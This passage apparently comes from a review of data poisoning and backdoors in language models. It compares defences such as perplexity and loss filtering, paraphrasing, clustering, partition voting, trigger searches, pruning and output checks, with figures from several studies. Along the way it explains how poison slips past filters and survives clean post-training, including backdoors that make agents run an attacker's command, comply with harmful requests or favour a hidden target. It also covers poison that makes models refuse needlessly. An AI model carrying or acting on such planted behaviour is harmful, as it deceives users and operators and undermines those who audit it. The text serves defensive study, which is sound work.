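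Developers can block sources they know are malicious, as *TildeOpen LLM* did with the Pravda network's domains. If they only suspect a source, they can keep its text and give trusted text more weight. Wang and colleagues tried this on their small translation system by repeating the trusted sentence pairs during training. This partly blocked the attack but lowered the system's BLEU score by more than 2 points, from about 23. They attribute most of that loss to a mismatch in subject matter, because the trusted pairs came from talks and the test from news. The system still did much better than one trained only on the trusted pairs, which scored 18.9.

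### Duplicates and templates

Developers remove duplicate documents mainly to save computation and reduce memorisation, but this also limits an attacker who posts one page many times. In Graf and colleagues' test with planted comments, removing duplicates had no effect on how many poisoned pages survived, probably because the same comment under two different articles produces two different documents. Removing repeated passages could catch these comments, but would also delete quotations, recipes and legal notices that many sites reproduce.

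An attacker can also avoid repetition by having a language model write every document separately. Hu and colleagues generated their poison from 10,000 technical topics in up to 50 styles, including changelogs and forum answers. Every document contained the same malicious command, so a simple text search for it would find them all, but a defender who didn't know the command would see ordinary technical writing.

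Some poison has a recognisable format. Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs as chats with a label before each speaker's turn, which Graf and colleagues consider easy to filter. To see what an attacker would lose by dropping the labels, Graf and colleagues compared poison with and without them, at 0.1% of the training tokens. In their largest pretrained model, labelled poison raised the favoured brand's score by 19.0 percentage points and unlabelled poison by 18.2. After instruction tuning, the labelled poison still had an effect of 2.6 points and the unlabelled poison had none. Filtering out chat labels might therefore be worthwhile, even though attackers can leave them out.

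Hu and colleagues' results suggest that filtering out text that follows a template would not stop their agent backdoor. In most of their tests, the backdoor survived post-training better when it was planted with plain statements of fact than with sample conversations, and the plain statements have no template to filter.

### Removing improbable text

A perplexity filter discards the passages that a language model predicts least well. Schuster and colleagues tested one on the ungrammatical strings of words they had used as poison to move words in an embedding. Using GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, they removed 80% of the poison but also 20% of the real text, which came from Twitter. The loss might be smaller for edited prose, but 20% of the 5.9 trillion tokens used for Olmo 3 would be more than a trillion tokens.

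The team then reworked the poison in several ways to make it read more naturally. The filter now had to discard 50% to 70% of the real text to remove 80% of the poison. They also simulated a filter that discarded the more surprising half of all the text. This filter defeated the original attack for most of the 20 words tested, but it had almost no effect on the best reworked version, and the attacker's invented word still ranked second among the target word's neighbours.

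Perplexity filters are better suited to poison that teaches a model to write gibberish. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents each contained hundreds of random tokens, which few ordinary documents do. However, computer code, lists of serial numbers and badly scanned pages can also have high perplexity.

The same perplexity filter would not help against the needless refusals described in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*. These refusals had a lower average perplexity than the original answers, so the filter would tend to remove the original answers first.

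### Removing examples that are hard to learn

If an example has the wrong label, a model that has learned the task from other examples will find the label improbable. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, will then be high. For a single label,

loss = −log(probability the model gives to that label)

A developer can train a model briefly, measure the loss of every example, discard the examples with the highest loss and train again on the rest. The loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to an example's label, rising from 0.1 at a probability of 90% to 2.3 at 10%.

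Wan and colleagues tested filtering by loss against 100 mislabelled examples that taught a model to treat James Bond's name as a sign of praise. They trained a model with 3 billion weights for two epochs (passes through the data), then measured the loss on each example. Discarding the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss removed half of the poison. In a training set of about 5,000, that meant discarding roughly 315 examples, 50 poisoned and 265 clean. After retraining, the model mislabelled 35.2% of negative texts about Bond, compared with 92.8% without the defence, and its accuracy on ordinary text fell by 3.0%.

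The result depends heavily on when the developer measures the losses.

| Training before measuring loss | Data discarded to remove half the poison |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22.4% |
| 2 epochs | 6.3% |
| 6 epochs | 53.2% |

Most examples are hard for a model before fine-tuning. After six epochs, the model has learned the poisoned examples too, and the method does slightly worse than discarding examples at random. Wan and colleagues could choose a good point in training to filter because they knew which examples were poisoned, but a developer under attack would have to guess.

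They also found a simpler defence that works on the same principle. The model learned the poison later than the ordinary examples, so stopping after two epochs instead of ten cut the error rate on Bond texts to 21.4%, but it also lowered accuracy by 4.5%. Training for ten epochs at a tenth of the learning rate gave an error rate of 29.9% and lowered accuracy by 8.0%. Developers who use these methods as a precaution lose accuracy even if nobody has attacked them.

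The filtering test covered only mislabelled examples. Clean-label poison should be harder to catch, but Wan and colleagues chose clean-label reviews that a surrogate model misjudged, so these might still have fairly high losses.

### Comparing word counts

A made-up trigger has to appear in the poison many times, so another approach is to look for words that are much more common in a new dataset than in a trusted one. In an invented example, a nonsense word appears 200 times in the new dataset and at most once in the trusted one, while "tea" appears 60 and 50 times. The ratio is at least 200 for the nonsense word and 1.2 for "tea", so the filter discards every example that contains the nonsense word.

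Schuster and colleagues point out that this works less well on text from the open web, because new words appear there all the time and can quickly become popular. Counting existing words wouldn't have exposed their attack either. Their poison for the résumé search engine raised the count of each targeted term by at most 13%, and their translation poison by at most 3%.

Draganov and colleagues tested word counts and several other defences on fine-tuning data. Their own poison, Phantom Transfer, consists of ordinary-looking answers that carry a hidden preference. To check that the defences worked at all, they first used them on attacks from earlier research. The table shows the share of each dataset's poison that two of the defences removed. The last row shows how much clean data they removed by mistake.

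| Data | Word counts | Review by a language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples with a made-up trigger string | 100% | 100% |
| Facts that lead a model to imitate Hitler † | 100% | 100% |
| Answers about Israeli dishes that change a model's behaviour elsewhere † | 0% | 100% |
| Phantom Transfer, four targets | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Phantom Transfer, four targets † | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |
| Clean concise answers | 3.6% | 7.8% |

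† The defender knew how the attack worked, or had a clean version of the same dataset for comparison.

The trigger string was easy to find because it had no legitimate use. On Phantom Transfer, the word counts mostly picked up irrelevant features such as code formatting, and removed about the same share of the poisoned data as of the clean data.

### Asking a language model to review the data

A language model can read far more examples than a person and can judge meaning as well as word counts. Draganov and colleagues tested GPT-5.1-mini as a filter. In the basic version, it read 1,000 examples, listed suspicious themes and removed whatever matched them. In the stronger version, the researchers also told it the target, the method and the teacher model, and gave it examples of openly slanted text, but it still removed no more than 5.8% of the poison.

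This test is weaker evidence against filtering than it seems, because the reviewer, GPT-5.1-mini, had already removed what it could detect when Draganov and colleagues made the datasets. A real attacker could filter the data this way too, but the test doesn't show whether a different or more capable reviewer would have caught more.

The datasets were also entirely poisoned, so removing 6% of the examples left only poisoned ones. The attack seems to depend on the share of examples that are poisoned, so the same detection rate might have been slightly more useful in a mixed dataset.

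*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of filters on a more realistic mixture of 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 harmless ones. The attack aimed to extract private training data rather than cause any of the three effects discussed here, but its examples also looked like ordinary requests and answers. The filters were several programs that look for unusual text, set to flag 2% of the data, and a language model that rated each example for relevance, safety and respect for confidentiality. Most setups caught none of the poisoned examples, while flagging 2% of the data at random would have caught about two.

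### Rewriting every answer

A developer can have another model paraphrase the whole dataset instead of searching it for poison. This should destroy any signal that depends on exact wording. However, the developer must pay to rewrite every example, and risks adding errors to good examples or making them bland.

Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase every answer in their datasets, then trained GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini on the paraphrased answers. The table shows how often each model named the target as its favourite. As a baseline, the team removed 10% of the examples at random.

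| Model | Target | Random removal | Informed review | Paraphrasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | Joseph Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Joseph Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
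| GPT-4.1 Mini | United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Paraphrasing lowered the average of these eight results from 58% to 36% and reduced seven of them. For Reagan on GPT-4.1 Mini, the score fell by more than two-thirds. The informed review lowered the average to 51%. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from their strongest defences as marginal, which is fair for the informed review but understates the effect of paraphrasing.

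The United Kingdom's score on GPT-4.1 Mini rose instead, from 36% to 52%, but this may be chance. Each figure comes from only 50 questions, and removing a random tenth of the data changed two of GPT-4.1's scores by 16 and 17 points compared with no defence. On a broader measure that also counts similar answers, the United Kingdom's score on GPT-4.1 Mini fell from 52% to 40%. Paraphrasing still did not stop the attack. Most of the paraphrased datasets left the rate above 20%, far higher than after clean training.

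Some developers already rewrite web pages with a language model to get cleaner pretraining data. Graf and colleagues tested this on different kinds of poison. Rewriting removed the signal from gibberish poison and from poison that teaches a model to repeat its instructions, but about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims survived. This is expected, because a good rewrite keeps the meaning and discards the noise. An attacker planting claims could make up for the loss by placing one and a half times as much text.

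### Clustering

Clustering methods represent each example's content as a list of numbers, then look for examples that lie apart from the rest. One variant splits the data into groups and removes a suspicious one. Another finds the direction in which the examples differ most and removes those at the far end of that direction.

Draganov and colleagues tried four such methods on GPT-4.1 Mini's training data. After filtering, the model still named Catholicism 50–72% of the time, Reagan 64–82%, Stalin 49–76% and the United Kingdom 30–36%. Removing data at random gave similar results. But the methods rely on the poison being a minority that differs from a clean majority, and these datasets had no clean majority.

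The team also trained a classifier on labelled samples of their own poison, an advantage that no real defender would have. It correctly identified a sample as clean or as one of the four kinds of poison only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Filtering with it stopped the attack for Stalin and halved the score for Catholicism, but had less effect on Reagan and none on the United Kingdom. The filter probably also removes much of the clean data, since a classifier that guessed at random would discard four-fifths of all samples.

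Clustering has worked better where poison was a small part of the data. In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, You and Lowd (2025) trained classifiers on film reviews in which 5% of the examples contained a trigger. When the trigger was a tweet-like style, a clustering defence called CUBE cut the attack's success rate from 96% to 0%. Against a subtler version that used only informal wording, it cut the rate from 97% to 39%. When the trigger was a fixed sentence inserted into the review, the rate fell only from 96% to 95%.

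### What people notice

People would have been good at catching that inserted sentence. In a study by You and Lowd, seven students tried to pick out the texts that seemed wrong from pages that mixed ten poisoned reviews with ten clean ones. The table compares their results with two automatic measures of how closely a poisoned text resembles the original. Researchers often use such measures as evidence that poison is inconspicuous.

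| Trigger | ParaScore | Sentence similarity | Poison that people missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inserted sentence | 0.94 | 0.82 | 22% |
| Changed sentence structure | 0.91 | 0.69 | 38% |
| Tweet-like style | 0.88 | 0.60 | 54% |
| Informal wording only | 0.91 | 0.64 | 64% |

The inserted sentence scored highest on both automatic similarity measures, but people spotted it more often than any other attack. Inserting a sentence leaves all the original words in place, so the text stays very similar to the original, but a reader sees at once that the new sentence doesn't belong. Similarity scores alone are therefore weak evidence that an attack is stealthy.

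The students also agreed with the labels on reviews poisoned by the attack that changed sentence structure only 18% of the time, compared with 93% for the original reviews. The rewriting had garbled the reviews so badly that an attack meant to be clean-label was in practice dirty-label, and some of its success probably came from the wrong labels.

The students knew they were looking for poisoned text, and half of what they saw was poisoned. A worker who labels reviews all day with no reason to suspect an attack would probably miss more.

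### Voting between separately trained models

All the defences described so far can fail against an attacker who adapts to them, but partition aggregation has a mathematical guarantee. The developer divides the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each and uses the answer that most of the models give. They assign each document to a part using a fixed rule based only on that document's content, so adding one poisoned document changes only one part and at most one vote.

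A single changed vote can take one from the leading answer and give one to its rival, so it shrinks the lead by at most two. If a is the number of votes for the leading answer and b the number for the runner-up, then n poisoned documents can't change the result as long as

a − b > 2n

To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, whatever they contain, the developer would need at least 501 models that all agree. The attacker could then change 250 votes, but the original answer would still have a majority of 251.

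The cost becomes clear with a dataset the size of Olmo 3's:

5.9 trillion tokens ÷ 501 ≈ 11.8 billion tokens per model

That is about what Souly and colleagues used to train their smallest model, which had 600 million weights. The developer would have 501 weak models instead of one strong one, and would have to run all of them to answer each question. For the same guarantee against the 2,500 documents in Hu and colleagues' smallest attack, the developer would need 5,001 models, each trained on about 1.2 billion tokens.

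Voting also works better for classification than for generating text. Five hundred models can all label a review negative, but they won't write the same paragraph about it. They could vote on one token at a time, but the guarantee would then apply to each token separately, and only where the winning token led by a wide margin.

The guarantee is weakest on questions of opinion. If clean models split 260 to 241 over which of two phones is better, the guarantee holds only for up to nine poisoned documents.

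### Why plausible claims get through

Filters work best against attacks on output quality, at least when the poison is gibberish. Random characters have high perplexity, disappear when text is rewritten and seldom occur in useful text, so a developer loses little by deleting them. Attacks on quality that use fluent refusals are harder to filter.

Planted opinions are hard to filter out because they contain no distinctive marker. A page that praises one car maker may be an advertisement, a customer's honest view or an attack, and the wording can be identical in all three. A developer who deleted all strong praise would lose most reviews and probably make the model's opinions less representative. An attack differs in that many pages with a common origin promote the same view, but most pretraining filters evaluate one document at a time. To find the pattern, developers need records of where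 and when each text appeared.

False facts are slightly easier to filter out in principle, because a reviewing model could compare a claim with facts it has already learned. This would catch the claim that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest, but not an invented side effect of a little-known drug or a false account of last week's news, because the reviewer would have nothing to compare them with. The reviewer would also have trouble with honest text, because novels, history books and fact-checking articles contain many false statements that a model needs to read in context.

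Wang and colleagues doubt that a sentiment analyser, language model or grammar checker could find altered sentences with high precision, especially if the defender doesn't know the target. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are poisoned, and it is low when poison is rare. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a billion documents include 250 poisoned ones, and that a filter catches all 250 but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 10 million documents, of which one in 40,000 would be poisoned. The developer could delete them all and lose only about 1% of the data, but could not tell from reading a sample whether anyone had attacked the model.

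## Can a poisoned model be detected or repaired?

Developers can often weaken a planted behaviour by training the model on examples that contradict it, but they need to know roughly what the behaviour is. Training on general clean data is less reliable, and in one experiment a backdoor became much more effective afterwards. Finding a backdoor without knowing its trigger is difficult even for someone who has the model's weights. Checking the model's output avoids some of these problems, but works best for failures that are easy to define, such as gibberish or a false statement about a well-documented drug.

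### Limiting how much the model learns

One precaution is to train the model less. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, shorter training and a lower learning rate each weakened the James Bond attack considerably but reduced accuracy somewhat. A smaller model resisted the clean-label poison better, but smaller models are less capable in general and were more vulnerable to the attack that made answers useless.

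An attacker can compensate for a lower learning rate by adding more poisoned examples. In Souly and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5-turbo, cutting the learning rate by a factor of 16 increased the number of poisoned examples needed by a factor of only 4.5. A lower rate also increased the number needed for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The order of the training data also matters. When Souly and colleagues placed all the poison at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack worked much less well if the learning rate fell steadily during training, because the last adjustments to the weights were tiny. When they placed the poison at the beginning, the backdoor faded as clean training continued. After 100,000 clean examples it had almost disappeared, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

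A developer could therefore train on the least trusted data first and finish with trusted data. Some developers already do something similar for other reasons. Olmo 3's developers, for example, trained it on selected material after the main part of pretraining. Hu and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well poison survives such a stage.

### Does later clean training remove the poison?

Further pretraining on clean data weakens a backdoor slowly. Souly and colleagues took a nearly finished copy of Pythia and trained it on five batches of pure poison, about 5,100 examples, to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. They then trained it on the remaining clean batches from its original training, about a million examples. The attack success rate fell roughly logarithmically, so each doubling of the clean training removed about the same number of percentage points. The backdoor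 still worked some of the time at the end.

The clean training also made the backdoor harder to find. Right after the poisoning, strings that resembled the trigger sometimes also made the model switch to German. Clean training quickly stopped these accidental activations, but the real trigger kept much of its effect.

In other runs, Souly and colleagues varied how densely they packed the poison into each batch. All the models reached a success rate of almost 100%, but the backdoors then faded at different speeds under clean training. One fell faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A high success rate just after poisoning is therefore a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last. There were too few runs to explain why the speeds differed.

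Examples that contradict the planted behaviour worked much faster. The team wrote questions in German with answers in English, none of which contained the trigger, and used them to correct two poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models, which had learned the backdoor from 90 and 180 poisoned examples in sets of 10,000. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and with 100 or more its success rate was below 30%, though it did not reach zero. On Pythia, 2,000 corrective examples brought the rate close to zero. Fine-tuning Pythia first on the 52,000 ordinary instructions in Alpaca made little difference.

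This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew that the planted behaviour was a switch to German. The repair was also crude, because a model that learns to answer German questions in English may have lost its backdoor but is less useful to German speakers. Souly and colleagues used the switch to German as a stand-in for harmful behaviour. A similar repair for harmful behaviour might teach a model to refuse too much.

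They also suspect that OpenAI's service fine-tunes only a small number of weights, which might make a backdoor planted through it easier to undo. They cite earlier work in which backdoors fine-tuned into one of Anthropic's Claude models survived standard post-training, especially in larger models.

### A backdoor that emerged during clean training

Hu and colleagues tested whether the effects of poisoning persist through a longer sequence of training. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data so that the trigger would make the model run an attacker's program. They then used only clean data to turn the model into an agent that types commands into a computer, in three stages: fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, training on 9,369 preference pairs about safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

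The table shows the results for the 4-billion-weight model poisoned with statements of fact, with either a company's name in a file path or a rare string as the trigger. Each figure is an average over three training runs. "Any of 32" is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the planted command, and "single attempt" is the share of all attempts that did.

| After this stage | Company name, any of 32 | Company name, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
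| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The attack's success rate rose sharply during clean fine-tuning and then hardly changed. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and replies. Fine-tuning taught it that format, which enabled it to act on what it had learned from the poisoned data. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore badly underestimate the danger.

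The single-attempt rate of 50.9% better reflects the risk of an attack for a user making one request. The rates for the rare string are much lower, and the successes were concentrated in a small share of prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per attempt, about 44% of prompts would have succeeded at least once in 32 attempts (1 − 0.982³² ≈ 0.44), but only 10.5% did.

The gap between the triggers is hard to interpret because the requests differed too. The company-name test used requests to set up software or machines. One published example asks for a remote setup script, and downloading and running a program is a natural response to that request. In the rare-string test, the team excluded requests to download or install anything, so the planted command had nothing to do with the task.

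Models trained without poison never wrote the planted command in either test. Poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the team removed the rare string from the request. But Hu and colleagues do not report testing the setup requests without the company's name, so it is unclear how much of the 92.7% depends on the name.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Once post-training was complete, they chose the right program for a command-line task 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model.

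When the team used only 250 poisoned documents, the planted command never appeared after any of the clean stages in five runs covering three model sizes and both triggers. Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack had worked with 250 documents, but they measured it before post-training.

### What could explain the differences?

Post-training seems best at removing behaviour that it directly trains against. Safety training removed Zhang and colleagues' backdoor for harmful requests but not their other three attacks. Souly and colleagues' corrective examples trained the model not to write in German. Hu and colleagues' clean data trained the agent to use commands but not to avoid the planted one.

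The corrective data can work without the trigger, as Souly and colleagues' examples did. This helps a defender who suspects a behaviour but does not know what activates it. It helps less against gibberish, because a corrective example without the trigger is then just an ordinary answer, and the gibberish in Zhang and colleagues' study persisted after training on many ordinary answers.

Opposition can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 100,000 clean examples that erased the backdoor in Llama were harmless instructions, not refusals of harmful requests. That backdoor came from a small amount of poison at the start of fine-tuning, whereas Hu and colleagues spread roughly 500,000 poisoned documents throughout pretraining. A behaviour trained so many times may take longer to remove.

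Backdoors may also be harder to remove from larger models. In Hu and colleagues' study, the final success rate for the company-name trigger was 13.1% in a model with 600 million weights, 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion. However, results varied widely between training runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the model with 1.7 billion weights. Souly and colleagues repaired a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, so size alone does not make a backdoor permanent.

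Studies conflict on which wording helps poison survive later training. In Hu and colleagues' study, statements of fact survived far better than sample conversations. The researchers suggest that clean conversations overwrite a planted pattern of response but not a planted belief. In Graf and colleagues' brand experiment, only the poison written as labelled conversations still had an effect after instruction tuning, and that effect was small. The two studies also planted different behaviours in models of different sizes.

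A direct test would be to fine-tune copies of one of Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents on setup requests answered with safe commands. Some copies could be trained on requests that contain the trigger, the company's name, and others on requests that do not. Comparing both groups with copies trained on the same number of unrelated tasks would show whether it matters more that the examples contradict the poisoned behavior or that they contain the trigger.

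### Asking the model questions

The simplest way to look for poisoning is to question the finished model. Draganov and colleagues asked models questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and had GPT-5 judge whether something seemed off. They tested models that their Phantom Transfer attack had given a hidden preference for Ronald Reagan, along with unpoisoned models for comparison.

GPT-5 flagged 100% of the evaluations of poisoned models, but also 30% of the evaluations of unpoisoned ones. That false alarm rate makes the test a poor way to screen many models. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are poisoned and the same rates apply to whole models. The test would flag all 10, along with 297 clean ones, so only about one in 31 flagged models would be poisoned.

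The test also suits this attack unusually well, because the auditor asks the model to name its favourites, which are what the attack changes. A model poisoned to recommend one printer or misdescribe one drug could answer all such questions normally.

Draganov and colleagues used a system called Petri to interview the models automatically, but the interviews hardly distinguished the poisoned models from the clean ones. The team also tried pre-fill audits, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's answer, such as the start of a sentence about its loyalties, and the model continues from there. The audits gave mixed results, and the team could use them only on models with openly available weights.

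Direct questions and pre-filled answers were substantially worse at detecting poisoning in models with a trigger. The team trained these models on 25,000 poisoned examples and 25,000 clean ones, so that they would favour Catholicism when a question mentioned Reagan. An auditor who asks about religion without mentioning Reagan sees mostly normal answers.

But a trigger based on meaning can be easier to set off by accident than an exact string. Questions that mentioned the United States also made these models name Catholicism more often, though less than questions about Reagan did. Hu and colleagues' company-name trigger worked equally well with file paths that were not in the poison. An auditor who tries many subjects, companies and countries might therefore notice such a backdoor without finding the attacker's exact wording.

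### Searching for the trigger

An auditor can also search for the trigger systematically. To test such searches, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 poisoned models in *ToxScreen* by fine-tuning six models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, on data that was usually 10% poison. The planted behaviours were complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, answering in a very negative tone, and speaking badly of one named person.

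The imagined defender has the model's weights and knows which kind of behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean version of the model, and doesn't know whether anyone has poisoned the model. This describes an outside auditor better than a developer, who would usually have both the data and earlier copies of the model.

The most successful method was trial and error. The team took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger, and inserted each one into about 150 prompts. They then ranked the tokens by how often the planted behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and attack, and was in the top three in 17.

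These results show that a trigger often stands out once someone tries it, but not that an auditor would find it, because the researchers put the trigger in the list and inserted every token at the position used in the poisoned data. The search also requires about 3.6 million answers per model (24,000 × 150). Testing every pair of these tokens would mean 576 million candidates, so the method is impractical for longer phrases.

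Nor does a high rank prove that the model has a backdoor. The table gives examples for two of the planted behaviours.

| Model | Planted behaviour | Rank of the real trigger | What else the search found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Complies with harmful requests | 1 | Half of the other tokens worked at least 53% of the time |
| Qwen3-4B | Complies with harmful requests | 345 | Hundreds of other tokens worked better |
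| Qwen3-4B | Labels harmful requests as safe | 1 | 97% of the other tokens also changed the label |
| OLMo-3-7B | Labels harmful requests as safe | 23 | Other tokens worked better |

In the third row, the trigger ranks first, but almost any token would have caused the same mistake, so an auditor who did not already know the trigger could not have picked it out. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model so easily misled is suspicious in itself. That may be true, but poor safety training could also make a model this easy to mislead. Hughes and colleagues do not give an overall false-alarm rate for each type of attack, so we cannot compare their ranks with Draganov and colleagues' 100% and 30%.

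Searches that used gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the real one, only other strings that produced the behaviour. This is a basic difficulty with working backwards from behaviour to trigger, because many inputs can make a model misbehave and the search stops at the first one it finds.

### Separating triggers from other strings

To distinguish planted triggers from these other strings, Hughes and colleagues looked at the model's internal calculations. They began with a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to a behaviour such as refusal. For an input x and weights θ, they measured how strongly the model's activity pointed in that direction, a quantity they call B. They then calculated

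M = ∂²B ÷ (∂θ ∂x)

This measures how a small change to the input alters the influence of the weights on refusal. M is a huge table of numbers, so they summarised it by its largest singular value, σ₁, which is the greatest effect that any input change of a fixed size can have. For each candidate string c they computed

ρ(c) = σ₁ with the string ÷ σ₁ without it

A ρ value of 1 means the string makes no difference to this measure. A low value suggests that the model is bypassing its usual refusal mechanism. For example, one Llama model had learned to comply with harmful requests when the prompt mentioned Joe Biden under various names. Mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered compliance, up to 97% of the time, and the names had ρ values between 0.14 and 0.22.

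The team then kept only strings that produced the behaviour at least 30% of the time and had a ρ of 0.80 or less. They report that this removed most of the misleading strings and kept nearly all the real triggers. The ρ cut-off needs testing on new models, since it is 0.70 in the description of the method but 0.80 in the main results. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a measurable internal direction for the behaviour, which an auditor might have for refusal but probably not for a false claim about one drug.

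Another approach is to extract poisoned training examples from the model's weights. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, using the fact that models memorise some of their training text. Hughes and colleagues point out that this method assumes every poisoned prompt starts with the same fixed phrase, so it doesn't extend to triggers whose position varies.

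Poisoning barely changed most ordinary benchmark scores, but it unexpectedly moved scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by as much as 10% compared with clean models trained on the same unpoisoned data. Backdoors for harmful requests lowered the score, while those for negative sentiment raised it. To use this change as a clue, an auditor would need a comparable clean model, which the defender Hughes and colleagues describe does not have.

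### Removing parts of the model

If a backdoor occupies a small part of a model, deleting that part might remove the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues tested this by removing some of a model's weights or components, a method called pruning. They measured the attack success rate and the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

For backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, removing half of the attention heads cut the average success rate from about 21% to 10%. Removing half of the MLP layers cut it to 7%. The models kept about three-quarters of their MMLU score, so removal weakened the backdoors more than general ability. However, a developer would be unlikely to release a model with that much loss in ability.

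Pruning worked less well on negative sentiment. Removing half of the components lowered the attack's success rate from 46% to about 26% and the MMLU score from 58% to about 44%. Removing 90% raised the success rate to between 61% and 81%, but the MMLU score fell to the level of guessing, which left the models useless. A language model judged the sentiment, and it may have been responding partly to how damaged the text was.

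### Checking what the model writes

A provider can also check a model's answers before users see them, without changing the model. The provider doesn't need to know the trigger, because the check only has to recognise the effects of the poisoning. Gibberish is the easiest to catch, since the provider can use a second language model to measure each answer's perplexity and withhold those that score too high. A length limit stops endless text.

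Detecting false facts requires a reference to compare them with. Alber and colleagues checked medical answers against a knowledge graph, a database of known relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. Their program turns an answer into short claims, each linking two medical terms, and flags the answer if any claim is missing from the graph.

Checking passages against a medical knowledge graph caught 91.9% of harmful content. The F1 score, which combines that rate with precision (the share of flagged passages that were harmful), was 85.7%, which implies a precision of about 80%. Precision would be lower in ordinary use if harmful answers were rarer than in the test. The check would also flag a correct statement about a new treatment that the graph does not yet include, and it cannot be used for subjects that have no such graph.

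A different check compares two models as they write. In *CleanGen* (2024), Li, Xu and colleagues look at how probable each next token is according to the suspect model and a reference model. They calculate

suspicion = probability in the suspect model ÷ probability in the reference model

If the ratio exceeds a set threshold, the system uses the reference model's token instead. For example, suppose a poisoned model gives a printer brand a 60% chance of being the next token and the reference model gives it 2%. The ratio is 30, so a system with a threshold of 20 would replace the brand name. Li and colleagues tested the method on five backdoor attacks and report that the attacks succeeded less often than with five other defences.

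The reference model can have flaws of its own, as long as the same attacker hasn't poisoned it. That is a reasonable assumption when the poison was in one company's fine-tuning data, but a weaker one when it was on web pages, because two companies may have collected the same pages. The method works best when the planted behaviour depends on a few improbable tokens. It may work less well on a critical answer about a politician, which may consist entirely of words to which the reference model assigns fairly high probability, each a little less favourable than it might have been.

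For agents, checks can apply to their actions. Hu and colleagues recommend restricting what an agent can access, allowing only approved commands, asking a person to confirm risky ones, or having a classifier screen each command before it runs. They did not test these defenses against their backdoor. A person who has asked the agent to run a setup script might well approve the planted command, so a list of approved download addresses would probably be safer than asking for confirmation.

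### Which defence suits which effect?

The table matches the main defences to the three effects. Where no study has tested a pairing, it follows from how the defence works.

| Defence | Access needed | Meaning | Sentiment | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct questions | Ability to chat with the model | Only facts the tester thinks to ask about | Good for planted favourites, with many false alarms | Finds needless refusals, but not gibberish behind an unknown trigger |
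| Searching for triggers | Millions of answers and a way to score them | Only if the tester knows which falsehood to look for | Possible for short triggers | Possible for short triggers |
| Corrective training | Ability to fine-tune the model | Needs correct answers on the affected subject | Needs balanced answers on the affected subject | Suits needless refusals better than triggered gibberish |
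| Knowledge graph | The model's answers | Good where a reliable database exists | No help with opinions | No help with gibberish |
| Reference model | Token probabilities and a second model | Works if the second model learned the true fact | Weak against a mild slant | Works for gibberish |
| Perplexity check | The answers and a second model | No help | No help | Good for gibberish, not for refusals |

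A business that uses a commercial chatbot can usually examine only the model's answers. It can question the model and check the answers for factual errors and gibberish, but it can't inspect or prune the weights. The developer can do all of these things and can also compare a new model with earlier ones.

Comparing a new model with an earlier one may be the most practical check for slanted answers, which have no reliable automatic test. A developer could ask both models the same questions about several hundred companies, politicians and countries, and have people review the subjects on which the tone changed most. Some changes would have innocent causes, such as a scandal reported since the earlier model's training. The method would also miss a slant already in the earlier model, or one that appears only with a trigger.
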